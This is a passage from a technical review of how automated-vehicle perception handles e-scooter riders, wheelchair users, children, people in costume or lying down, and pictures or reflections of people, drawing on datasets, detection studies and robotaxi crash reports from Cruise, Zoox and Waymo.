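Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021), in *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes*, built one of the first detectors for e-scooter riders. They started with YOLOv3, a standard detector that labelled these riders as persons. Their software then made each person's bounding box three times as wide and a quarter taller, extending it downwards to include any scooter. A second network used the image inside the enlarged box to classify whether the person was riding one.

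On cropped images, the second network was right 91% of the time. On whole street images, the complete system correctly identified 127 of 171 riders, labelled 13 as pedestrians and missed 31. Missing a rider is worse than mislabelling one. YOLOv3 failed to detect the missed riders, many of whom were far from the camera. It did even worse with people who were not on scooters, finding only 622 of 985.

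Parked cars tend to hide the scooter and the lower part of its rider. Gilroy and colleagues therefore assembled 1,130 test images in which other objects hid between 0 and 99% of the person. About half showed e-scooter riders and the rest showed pedestrians and cyclists. The earlier method had an accuracy of 0.439 on these images.

Gilroy and colleagues improved it by checking the shape of the box around each person. If the box was less than 2.5 times as tall as it was wide, the software assumed that something might be hiding the person's legs and extended the box downward. This change, together with a better detector and classifier, raised accuracy to 0.599. They report a 15.93% improvement, but that figure is in percentage points. Accuracy rose by about 36% relative to the earlier score.

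Even the higher score is modest, because software that found everyone in the images but never labelled anyone a scooter rider would have scored 0.519. The test was deliberately hard, and the researchers had pasted some of the obstructions onto the images, so the scores do not predict accuracy on a real street. But accuracy generally fell as more of the rider was hidden, and a better classifier can only partly solve that problem. When a parked car hides the whole scooter, a single image may contain no sign of it. Movement is then better evidence, because someone passing parked cars at 25 km/h is not walking, even if only their head and shoulders are visible.

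### MicroVision

The MicroVision dataset has a separate class for scooter riders. Rasch and Pai filmed in Gothenburg from July 2024 to June 2025 while riding an e-scooter, cycling and walking. They selected 8,706 images from almost 2,000 scenes, including 594 images with nothing to label. A detector generated initial bounding boxes, and three annotators corrected them.

The e-scooter rider class covers a scooter together with at least one person travelling on it, including someone waiting at a traffic light or just getting on. Scooters and bicycles without riders have separate classes, so a path predictor can treat a parked scooter as an obstacle and a rider waiting beside it as someone who may soon move off.

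The three annotators independently labelled the same 258 images, and the researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators at a time. They then trained three detectors and tested them on scenes kept out of the training data. The last three columns give average precision, calculated over ten levels of required overlap between the detector's box and the annotators'. A loosely fitting box therefore lowers the score even if its label is correct.

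| Class | Objects | Annotator agreement (κ) | RF-DETR | YOLO11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17,032 | 0.811 | 0.629 | 0.597 | 0.499 |
| Cyclist | 4,772 | 0.922 | 0.813 | 0.766 | 0.669 |
| E-scooter rider | 5,091 | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.865 | 0.789 |
| Bicycle without a rider | 4,289 | 0.761 | 0.597 | 0.518 | 0.431 |
| E-scooter without a rider | 3,682 | 0.728 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.510 |
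| All classes | 34,866 | 0.824 | 0.726 | 0.687 | 0.580 |

Rasch and Pai give the best overall score as 0.723 in their abstract and discussion but 0.726 in their results. The correct figure is 0.726, the average of RF-DETR's five class scores.

Annotators agreed most about e-scooter riders, and all three detectors scored highest on them. Much of the difference between the detectors' scores for riders and pedestrians comes from size, because many of the pedestrians were small figures in the background. The scores are therefore limited evidence that riders are easy to distinguish from pedestrians. Across all sizes, RF-DETR scored 26 points higher out of 100 for e-scooter riders than for pedestrians, but the gap was only 6 points among small objects and 8 among large ones.

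The scores for small objects matter most for a car. An object counts as small if its box covers fewer than 9,216 pixels. With a 90-degree lens and images of this resolution, a scooter rider would count as small beyond about 13 metres. At 40 metres, where the car in the earlier example should start braking, the rider would be about 44 pixels tall. Car cameras may have narrower lenses or higher resolution, which would make the rider larger in the image at a given distance. For small e-scooter riders, YOLO11 scored 0.574 and RF-DETR, a larger and slower model, scored 0.499.

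All three detectors scored lowest on bicycles without riders. Parked bicycles and scooters are often packed together and hide one another, and the annotators found them hard to label consistently. Fallen or folded scooters also caused errors because the dataset contains few of them. When a pedestrian was pulling a suitcase, RF-DETR sometimes got both the box and the label wrong.

Most of the images show daylight and good weather, which limits how far developers can apply the results to night driving. *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Mathew, He and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which around 40% of e-scooter injuries happened at night. All the images also come from one city, and Rasch and Pai filmed them from the viewpoint of people walking or riding, often on pavements and cycle paths, rather than from a car.

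*MicroVision* has no class for skateboards, and it leaves out monowheels and low-speed mopeds as too uncommon. Its definition of a pedestrian excludes anyone on a vehicle, so a skateboarder's label depends on whether the annotator considers a skateboard a vehicle. Skateboards are probably harder to detect than scooters because they have no upright post or handlebar. The low retrieval scores for skateboards in *SearchAD* suggest that examples are also hard to collect.

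### Choosing a class

Developers can group small-device riders with pedestrians, group them with cyclists or give them a separate class. They can also put all these road users in a single vulnerable-road-user class and rely on measured speed.

Merging these riders with pedestrians takes the least work, since a standard person detector may do it anyway. Crash data give this choice some support. *A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) cites a US analysis by Karpinski and colleagues, who found that e-scooter riders' collisions resembled those of pedestrians, particularly at night and at junctions without signals. This is a good reason to test a car with scooter riders in the places where pedestrians get hit, but the two groups may still move differently in the seconds before a collision.

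A path predictor trained on a merged class would also learn mostly from people walking. nuScenes has more than 500 boxes of adults for every box in its personal-mobility class, so the predictor could do badly on every scooter rider with almost no effect on its average error.

Grouping these riders with cyclists gives a better first estimate of their speed. But Kegalle and colleagues cite a study in which e-scooter riders were more likely than cyclists to weave through pedestrians. In their own study, riders found it hard to signal turns by hand because they risked losing control when they let go of the handlebar. A predictor that relied on arm signals would therefore work less well for e-scooter riders.

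In December 2021 Argo AI and the League of American Bicyclists, a US advocacy group, published six guidelines for automated vehicles, reproduced in Telematics Wire's *Argo AI and The League of American Bicyclists establish autonomous vehicle guidelines*. Under the first, developers should make cyclists a distinct class because their behaviour differs from that of "scooter users or pedestrians". The class should include people on recumbent bicycles, electric bicycles and unicycles. Under the second, developers should use motion models specific to cyclists, who may ride between lanes of cars, walk their bicycles or swerve around an opening car door.

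The argument for separating cyclists from pedestrians is sound, but the guidelines don't specify how to classify scooter riders. A developer could comply by separating out cyclists while still labelling scooter riders as pedestrians, which would improve predictions only for cyclists. Some of the reasons for separating cyclists also apply to scooter riders, who likewise have to swerve around opening car doors.

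The guidelines have since gained wider support. Cruise, which then ran a robotaxi service, endorsed the version in the League of American Bicyclists' *Autonomous Vehicle-Cyclist Interaction Guidelines* (2023). Waymo's *Advocacy Meets Innovation* describes the company's endorsement of the League's work on cyclist safety. In *A bike-first standard for “self-driving” claims*, the Californian cycling group CalBike asks regulators to make the principles binding.

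According to MoBikeFed (2026), the League has also campaigned for nearly a decade for a "vision test" that would set minimum standards for how automated vehicles detect and respond to all road users. Such a test could protect scooter riders however a developer classified them, because it would cover how the car responds as well as what it detects.

MicroVision is good evidence that a separate class for e-scooter riders can work, at least at close range and in daylight. However, someone has to decide which devices the class covers and update it whenever a new device becomes popular. The software may also relabel a rider from "scooter rider" to "pedestrian" and back as parked cars hide the scooter. If it discards an object's history each time the label changes, as Uber's did, adding a class creates another way for it to lose track of a rider's speed.

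A single vulnerable-road-user class avoids those changes. Mathew and colleagues tested a braking rule that does not depend on the kind of road user at all. The car brakes when someone ahead is closer than

safe distance = max(v² ÷ 2a, T × v) + buffer,

where v is the car's speed, a is its maximum braking deceleration and T is a time gap. In their simulation the car travelled at 5.6 metres per second, with T set to 2 seconds and a buffer of 3 metres, so the safe distance was about 14 metres.

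The researchers based the simulation on a real encounter recorded during about 10 hours of driving in Indianapolis. The recordings contained no near-collisions, so they shifted the timing so that the car's and scooter's paths overlapped. Without the braking rule, the car hit the scooter in all three runs, even when the simulated rider tried to steer away. In the two runs with the rule, the car avoided the scooter.

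The experiment involved one encounter at about 20 km/h and tested braking more than detection. The rule also ignores the direction in which the other person is moving. At 50 km/h, the same settings give a safe distance of about 31 metres. The car would brake for many people walking along the pavement ahead unless developers limited the rule to people in or near its path.

Measured speed does not help with a rider waiting at the kerb. A separate label is therefore most useful for people who are stationary or have just come into view. Once someone is moving, the car should rely on their measured speed and keep tracking them as the same person if the label changes.

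While the speed is still uncertain, assuming the faster one slows the car only slightly. In the earlier example, braking at 2.4 m/s² for half a second while measuring the man's speed would slow the car by only about 4 km/h. If he turned out to be walking, the car could then carry on. Under the fifth guideline from Argo AI and the League, automated vehicles should likewise slow down when a cyclist's intentions are uncertain.

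### Collisions with robotaxis

None of these classes would have prevented the fault behind a 2025 recall by Zoox. On 8 May, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the first impact.

Accounts of the moment of impact differ slightly. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), filed with NHTSA, describes the robotaxi as stopped, while Claims Journal (2025) describes it as turning at low speed. NBC Miami's *Amazon's Zoox robotaxi unit issues second software recall in a month* reports that it had braked to yield at an intersection. A car that had paused partway through a turn would fit all three accounts.

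According to the filing, the software could lose track of a vulnerable road user lying at certain points right beside the vehicle. This could happen when the vehicle was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, and the vehicle might then drive off. Zoox considered the fault highly unlikely at higher speeds, where a separate system would also detect an impact and alert remote staff. The company paused its driverless service, updated the software and recalled 270 vehicles.

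Claims Journal described the update as improving how the vehicles track "nearby pedestrians", but the filing uses the broader term "vulnerable road user". The difference could matter in a perception requirement, because a rule about pedestrians and a rule about scooter riders might both leave out someone who has fallen off a scooter. MicroVision's rules have a similar gap, because they cover a fallen scooter but do not mention a fallen rider.

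Gilroy and colleagues describe an early attempt by Nguyen and colleagues to detect such falls. The system detected people and scooters separately and treated a horizontal person as a possible fall. Nguyen and colleagues validated it on only 60 images, too few to establish whether it would work in traffic.

In three crash reports from 2026, a scooter rider hit a Waymo car that was stationary or almost stationary. Waymo submitted the first report to NHTSA (2026) in January. It involved a car stopped at an intersection and listed no injuries. In June, a rider in Los Angeles ran into the back of a car waiting in a queue, fell and allegedly suffered moderate injuries, according to a report to NHTSA. The same month, a rider in San Francisco hit a car slowing for a red light, and Waymo's report to NHTSA listed no injuries.

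The two June reports use the word "scooterist", which could also mean someone on a seated motor scooter. A better label for the rider would probably have made little difference in any of the three crashes, because a car in a queue can do little to avoid someone approaching from behind.

The January report puts the rider in a category called "Non-Motorist: Scooter - Skateboard". Researchers can therefore separate these riders from pedestrians in the federal data, which they could not do with Arizona's four person types. The category does not distinguish scooters from skateboards. The published fields include weather, injuries and the car's movement, but not how the car's software labelled the rider, so researchers cannot use them to determine how often a wrong label contributes to a crash.

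## Wheelchair users, children, and people in unusual dress or posture

Wheelchair users, toddlers, people in inflatable dinosaur suits and people who have fallen over in the road are all pedestrians under almost any definition. NHTSA's definition, quoted in Waymo's *Pedestrian Safety Month*, covers people on foot, including those sitting or lying down, and Waymo adds wheelchair users and other people using mobility devices. But detectors are trained on images in which most people are adults walking or standing in ordinary clothes, and they can miss people who look different.

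An automated car can respond wrongly to a wheelchair user, a child, or someone in unusual dress or posture for three reasons, each with its own remedy. The training images may include too few people like them. The benchmark may exclude them from scoring, so developers don't see the errors. Or the detector may label the person correctly while the rest of the software predicts that they will move like a typical adult. More training images would do little to help if the car has already detected a child but predicts that the child will keep walking in a straight line.

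### Wheelchair users

Road collisions killed an estimated 528 wheelchair users in the United States between 2006 and 2012, Medical Xpress (2015) reported. Their risk of death was about 36% higher than that of other pedestrians. Almost half of the fatal crashes happened at intersections, and 39% of those intersection crashes happened where there were no traffic controls. At such an intersection, an automated car has to recognise that someone is crossing, because there is no red light to stop it.

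Driving datasets contain few wheelchair users, and the nuScenes benchmark excludes them. Researchers have collected separate images of people with mobility aids, but often in settings unsuited to automated driving. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions* (2025) describes one such set, of more than 17,000 images, as limited to hospitals and other indoor settings.

The team behind *PMMA* filmed outdoors, in a Montreal car park. Volunteers used three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes in front of a camera on a four-metre pole. The researchers trained seven detectors on part of the video and tested them on the rest. These are the average precision scores, out of 100, of the three that did best overall:

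| Person | YOLOX | Deformable DETR | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a wheelchair, moving it themselves | 72.2 | 69.5 | 62.2 |
| In a wheelchair that someone else is pushing | 70.8 | 64.3 | 59.7 |
| Pushing an occupied wheelchair | 59.9 | 57.6 | 58.5 |
| Walking with a walker | 34.4 | 23.8 | 52.2 |
| Without a mobility aid | 44.1 | 39.7 | 36.5 |
| With a cane | 8.8 | 14.0 | 8.7 |

All three detectors scored much higher on people in wheelchairs than on people with no aid. A wheelchair has a distinctive outline, which may make it easy for a detector to learn from enough examples. The shortage of examples in driving data is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than the shape of the chair.

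The test was easy, though. The team filmed everything on one day, and the same few wheelchairs probably appeared in both the training and the test video. The volunteers were graduate students who don't use mobility aids, so they may not have moved like people who do. A car's camera also sits much lower than four metres, so parked cars block more of its view.

The very low scores for canes are less serious than they look, because the detectors often confused people who had canes with people who did not, and a car that makes this mistake still detects a person. It may overestimate how fast that person will cross. Crossing a 3.5-metre lane takes 2.5 seconds at 1.4 metres per second and 4.4 seconds at 0.8 metres per second. The car can correct for this by measuring the person's walking speed.

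Tracking was less reliable. One test video contained 35 true tracks, but the software produced between 407 and 1,543, depending on the combination of detector and tracker. Some of the extra tracks were probably false alarms. Others would have appeared when the software lost a person and started a new track without their earlier positions, the same kind of information that Uber's software discarded in Tempe.

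Some wheelchair users travel backward, pushing against the ground with their feet. The US disability rights organisation DREDF describes a researcher who tested a model on images of a friend who moves this way. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should continue through the intersection, where it would have hit her. DREDF calls the evidence anecdotal, and a single test cannot show how common the problem is.

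More images of wheelchairs might not help her. If nearly all of them showed people rolling forward, a path predictor could learn that a chair moves in the direction it faces. It would then predict that she was leaving the road when she was entering it. If she moved at 1 metre per second, her predicted position would be 4 metres from her actual one after two seconds. As with a scooter rider, the remedy is to rely on her measured movement.

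The type of chair also affects movement, since many powered chairs can go faster than a person walks. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing mobility-aid datasets record only that a wheelchair is present. Its own test set of 467 images distinguishes manual chairs from powered ones. Models did well on clear images but worse under strong blur. The work was meant to help vehicles accommodate passengers in wheelchairs, and a car identifying a chair across a junction would usually have a worse view.

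### How often detectors miss children

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight existing detectors on 8,311 street images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. Two annotators marked people as adults or children. They considered only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, because the age of anyone smaller is hard to judge. This gave 19,524 adults and 591 children.

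The researchers then calculated a miss rate for each group:

miss rate = people missed ÷ all labelled people in the group

A detector missed a person if none of its boxes matched the annotators' box.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Children's rate ÷ adults' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
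| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 1.8 |

Every detector missed a larger share of children than of adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset (counting the day and night images from EuroCity Persons as separate datasets). Li and colleagues report an average gap of 20.14 percentage points. In relative terms, the children's miss rate was about 85% higher than the adults'.

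The first four detectors in the table are general-purpose, and the other four specialise in pedestrians. The general-purpose detectors missed fewer people, but the study did not count false positives, so they may just have reported more detections. That omission matters less when comparing one detector's miss rates for adults and children. Cascade R-CNN, for example, missed one adult in 20 and more than one child in four.

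The gap in miss rates between children and adults was 22 percentage points in daylight and 25 at night. The overall gap is smaller than both, at 20 points, because detectors do worse at night and the night images contained about 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children. Pooling all the images therefore raises the adults' miss rate more than the children's. The daylight figure is the most useful, because the miss rates imply that the night images contained only 71 children. With so few, the difference between the day and night gaps could easily be due to chance.

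Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often than adults because children are smaller. A child 1.1 metres tall appears about 50 pixels high at a distance where a 1.75-metre adult appears 80 pixels high. If size is the main reason, a higher-resolution camera would help more than extra images of children. Comparing children with adults who appear equally tall in the image would show how much of the difference in miss rates has another cause, such as too few children in the training data. The car has to stop for children and adults at the same distance, so a higher miss rate for children is not acceptable even if their size explains it.

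An overall miss rate can hide a failure to detect children, even though the benchmarks include them in their scoring. Children made up 2.9% of the labelled people, so a detector that found every adult and no children would have an overall miss rate of 2.9%, lower than that of any of the eight detectors. A perception requirement can prevent this by setting a separate limit for children.

Few earlier tests included enough children for a firm result. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) used 589 labelled people, about 41 (7%) of them children. Li and colleagues had 14 times as many children, but their detectors all date from 2021 or earlier and work on single camera images. A robotaxi in 2026 combines cameras with other sensors over many frames, so it should miss far fewer people of any age. Li and colleagues' study does not show whether the gap between adults and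 children would also shrink.

### Caution around children

A child may run into the road without warning, so a car that detects children perfectly still has to allow for how they move. Waymo's *Making sure our software won’t get spooked by vampires* (2015), published when the company was still a Google project, says the developers taught their cars to drive more cautiously around children for this reason. The software can only do this if it distinguishes children from adults. A class scheme with a single "pedestrian" label loses that distinction unless developers add age as an attribute.

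In 2023 The Intercept reported on internal documents from the robotaxi company Cruise, then owned by General Motors. One safety assessment, quoted in Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children*, warned that the cars "may not exercise additional care around children". TheStreet's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* adds that Cruise lacked data on situations involving children. After running simulations, the company could not rule out that a driverless car might have hit a child.

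The lack of data is a problem with training and testing, which is separate from the lack of additional care once the car has detected a child. In a test drive reported by The Daily Beast, for example, the software recognised a child-sized dummy, but the car's mirror still hit it at 28 mph.

Cruise told The Intercept that it had seen problems in simulation with tracking children at the roadside and had fixed them, but did not explain how. A spokesperson put the risk at one collision with a child every 300 million miles, and said that Cruise had since reduced it and that its cars had never hit a child on the road. Another spokesperson, Erik Moser, told TheStreet that the report was "misrepresenting" the company's practices.

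The clean record only weakly supports Cruise's estimate. Its November 2023 recall covered 950 driverless cars, and at the estimated rate each would have had to drive more than 300,000 miles before one such collision was expected across the fleet. Even if the true risk had been several times higher, Cruise might not yet have had such a collision.

### Robotaxi collisions with children

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign, moved quickly between it and the SUV in front, and entered the other lane. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph. She fell, walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

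According to Waymo's figures, reported in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the car detected the child and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. Using its own model, Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph.

On this account the detector did its job, and no better definition of a pedestrian would have revealed a child behind an SUV. The remaining question is whether the car should have been going more slowly. If it had begun braking just as hard at the same point, it would have stopped in time from

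√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph.

The girl was crossing about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, where the limit was 25 mph, so the car's speed of 17 mph was legal. If Waymo's rounded figures are right, a car that had kept to 15 mph past the school would have stopped just short of her. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the time of day, the school and the other children nearby (*Investigation PE26001*, 2026). As of March 2026, the NTSB had not yet determined the cause.

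KQED describes this as the second recorded contact between a Waymo car and a child. The other was probably an incident in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, when a car stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. It stayed there until emergency workers lifted it. Waymo said the teenager had tried to leave before the car stopped. A car designed to stay still after contact can therefore trap someone, although driving off might have injured the passenger more seriously.

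In August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell in a San Francisco crosswalk in front of a Waymo car that was pulling away from a stop sign. Her father, Ben Fisher, pushed her stroller between her and the car because he believed it was about to hit her. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell*, reports that the car stopped about 13 feet away. Waymo said the car had detected both of them and had already stopped before Fisher stepped in. Fisher saw the car signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, which supports Waymo's statement that it had detected someone but does not settle whether it had stopped before he stepped in.

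### Costumes

A costume changes how a person looks much more than how they move, so recognising people in costume depends mainly on having suitable training examples. In 2015 the team that became Waymo invited employees' families to gather around its parked cars in Halloween costumes, which provided sensor data on children with unusual outlines. Waymo (2019) showed camera footage from Arizona of people in inflatable dinosaur suits. According to the company, its system recognises that a group of people dancing on a corner in dinosaur suits is unusual.

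Slowing down for anything strange is a sensible precaution because it protects people whom the detector cannot classify. But neither post gives an error rate, and developers would struggle to calculate one from public data because none of the five datasets compared earlier has a label for people in costume. They count as ordinary pedestrians if annotators recognised them, and a detector that missed all of them would score almost as well as one that found them.

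Autoware's size limits for pedestrians might exclude a mascot with a very large head or a performer on stilts, even when the detector labels them correctly. The performer would also need more time to stop or turn than someone without stilts.

### People crouching or lying in the road

Someone crouching to pick up a dropped phone may look like a child or a piece of luggage. Someone lying down may be less than 40 centimetres high and look like debris. The EuroCity Persons benchmark does not test for this, because it ignores people who are lying down.

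Their movement is also hard to predict. The person with the phone is still but will probably stand up and walk on within seconds. The person lying down may not move at all, and the car must not treat that lack of movement as evidence that the object is safe to drive over.

### The 2023 Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a woman and dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the technical causes. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines their published findings into one timeline.

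The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman began crossing on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | She enters the crosswalk |
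| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | 17.6 mph | The software drops her track |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.3 | About 19 mph | The software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The robotaxi hits her |
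| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | Just above 0 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

The software recognised the woman at first and had been tracking her for half a minute before she reached the robotaxi's lane. The car accelerated the whole time she was in that lane because the software predicted that she would leave it before the car arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

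The prediction was correct, but the software did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her, even though the paths it had predicted for them were consistent with a collision. After the collision, the software lost track of her and labelled her a pedestrian only intermittently.

The robotaxi braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead and treated it as a possible vulnerable road user. This was a good design because it did not depend on the label, but the braking came about half a second after she entered the lane. At 18.4 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 16 feet to stop, and the robotaxi had 21.5 feet.

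Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" a pedestrian. According to technical findings quoted by Koopman, however, the car would have avoided contact completely if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. Cruise staff had called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian in such a situation. Koopman replies that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

The second mistake came at the moment of impact, when the software classified the collision as a side impact even though the front bumper hit the woman first. It relied on tracking data from just before the collision, when the car's own body hid much of her from the lidar. After a side impact, the car was designed to pull over out of traffic instead of making an emergency stop. A map error also contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

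The robotaxi stood still for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for Cruise's remote staff to intervene. It then dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body, which the software treated as a mechanical problem. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

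The car already had enough information to stay where it was, even without recognising her legs. It had tracked a pedestrian, lost her a few metres away and then hit something. Koopman argues that in such a situation the car should not move again without at least the approval of remote staff. A detector trained on more images of people under or beside cars might have recognised the legs.

Cruise recalled its software the next month. NHTSA's *Investigation PE23018* (2025) quotes the company as saying the fault could arise after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. The agency also reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of those caused injuries. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating.

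Zoox's recall four months later involved a similar fault. A requirement to detect pedestrians at 50 metres would not have prevented either fault. Developers also need to require the car to stay still when it can no longer detect people it recently tracked, until it has confirmed that none of them is underneath or beside it.

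## Pictures, projections and reflections of people

A detector can also report a person where there is only an image of one. The image may be a depiction on a surface such as a poster, a video screen or the side of a bus, or a projection of light onto a wall or road. In either case there may be nobody nearby. A reflection in a window, mirror or car body, however, shows a real person who is standing somewhere else, possibly in the automated car's path.

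A shop window can show both pictures and reflections of people. *PhysCount* (2026), which tests whether AI models count objects or only their appearances, has labelling rules for such scenes. Anything seen through the glass counts as real, an image on the surface of the glass counts as a reflection, and posters and screens count as neither. A shopper inside, a passer-by mirrored in the glass and a model on a poster would therefore get three different labels, even if they overlapped in the image.

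In November 2018, a camera system in the Chinese city of Ningbo wrongly recorded the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu as crossing against a red light. According to Tang (2018), the system had detected her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus. It displayed her as an offender on a large street screen, according to the South China Morning Post's *Facial recognition snares China’s air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*. Engadget (2018) reported that the police later deleted the offence and said they had improved the software. The system used a roadside camera to detect faces, but a car's camera can also mistake a picture for a person. Checking for movement would not have exposed the error, because the picture was moving across the junction with the bus.

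### Why one camera image is not enough

A camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled. The height of an object in the image is

h = f × H ÷ Z,

where H is its real height, Z is its distance and f is a constant of the camera. A person 1.8 metres tall at 20 metres and a picture 0.9 metres tall at 10 metres are therefore equally tall in the image. Detectors also learn what people look like from photographs, and a poster is often a photograph of a person. A detector that examines one frame at a time has little to tell them apart except the surroundings.

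*bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) shows one widely used detector marking people in a bus advertisement as pedestrians, and another marking people on a billboard as pedestrians. These are single examples, so they don't show how often the error happens.

Braun and colleagues provide better evidence from the EuroCity Persons dataset. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and developers discard those below a chosen threshold. As they raised the threshold, Braun and colleagues found that the total number of false positives fell, but depictions and reflections made up a growing share of those that remained. Some depictions and reflections scored high even when they were large in the image. Raising the threshold is therefore a poor remedy, because it may discard a real person in shadow before it discards a well-lit poster.

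Braun and colleagues suggest training detectors to recognise depictions and reflections as separate classes, which could help if the labels were reliable. But in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) found figures on posters and reflections on car bodies labelled "person-group-far-away" in the same dataset. They warn that such labels could teach a detector to report people who do not exist, and reward it for doing so. They make the same complaint about passengers visible through bus windows, although those are real people.

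The label may do less harm than they fear, because it may mark the dataset's ignore regions. That would still conflict with the benchmark's policy of counting detected posters as false positives. Huang and colleagues found 17 categories in the files, none of them for depictions or reflections, so a developer who wants to train on that class should first check that the files contain it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reflected Object Detection*, keep the ordinary class and add an attribute, "real" or "reflected". They gave five detectors an extra output for it and trained them to minimise

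total error = class error + box error + λ × real-or-reflected error,

where λ sets how much the new output matters. For driving, this would have the advantage of preserving the information that a reflected person exists somewhere. However, their 21,059 images show ten kinds of everyday object, such as chairs and cups, and the classes do not include people.

### Height, depth and movement

A car has more information than one image. Braun and colleagues point out that pedestrians should stand on the ground and have a plausible height. Software can check both at once if the road is flat and it knows the height of the camera, c. An object's real height is then

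H = c × h ÷ y,

where h is its height in the image and y is how far its feet are below the horizon in the image.

Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres above the road, and a bus 10 metres away carries a picture of a runner 1.7 metres tall, with feet half a metre above the road. The formula assumes that the runner's feet are on the ground, so it puts the runner 15.6 metres away and gives a height of

1.4 × 1.7 ÷ (1.4 − 0.5) ≈ 2.6 metres.

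The software can reject a picture of a person as too tall if it estimates the height at 2.6 metres. But if the picture shows a child 1.1 metres tall in the same position, the estimate is 1.7 metres, a normal height for an adult. The check can also reject a real person, because the estimate for someone 1.7 metres tall standing on a half-metre loading platform would also be 2.6 metres.

Lidar or a pair of cameras can measure depth directly. A runner printed on the side of a bus is in the same plane as the surface around it, whereas a person standing beside the bus is in front of that surface. As the car drives past, a real person also shifts against the background, while a picture stays in the same place on its poster.

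Tracking removes false positives caused by pictures less easily than some others, because a poster looks like a person in every frame. Braun and colleagues cite a reduction of up to 37%, but they attribute it to chance alignments, such as a post lining up with something behind it, that disappear as the camera moves.

The table compares what each cue usually shows.

| Cue | Depiction | Projection | Reflection in flat glass |
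|---|---|---|---|
| Measured depth | Flat, at the surface | Flat, at the surface | Behind the surface, with the depth of a body |
| Feet | Often above the ground or missing | Depends on where the light falls | Appear to touch the ground |
| Height calculated from the feet | Often implausible | Often implausible | Normal |
| Movement | With the surface, unless it is a video | Across the surface, or none | Like a person's, but mirrored |

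Researchers have found that some driver-assistance systems respond to projected images as if they were real objects. Nassi and colleagues tested projected road signs on a product that only warned the driver. A projected person should be easier to identify as fake than a projected sign, because lidar can measure a real person's body, whereas a real sign is flat like a projection.

Reflections in flat glass are the hardest to reject because they pass most of these checks. Reflections in a curved car body are easier to reject because the curve shrinks and distorts the figure.

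### How glass and mirrors mislead lidar and radar

Lidar measures how long a laser pulse takes to reach an object and return, and calculates the object's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. Glass lets part of the pulse through and reflects part of it. If a pulse hits a shop window 10 metres away, bounces to a pedestrian 3 metres from that point, and returns by the same route, the lidar reports what engineers call a ghost, a false object 13 metres away in the original direction, inside the shop.

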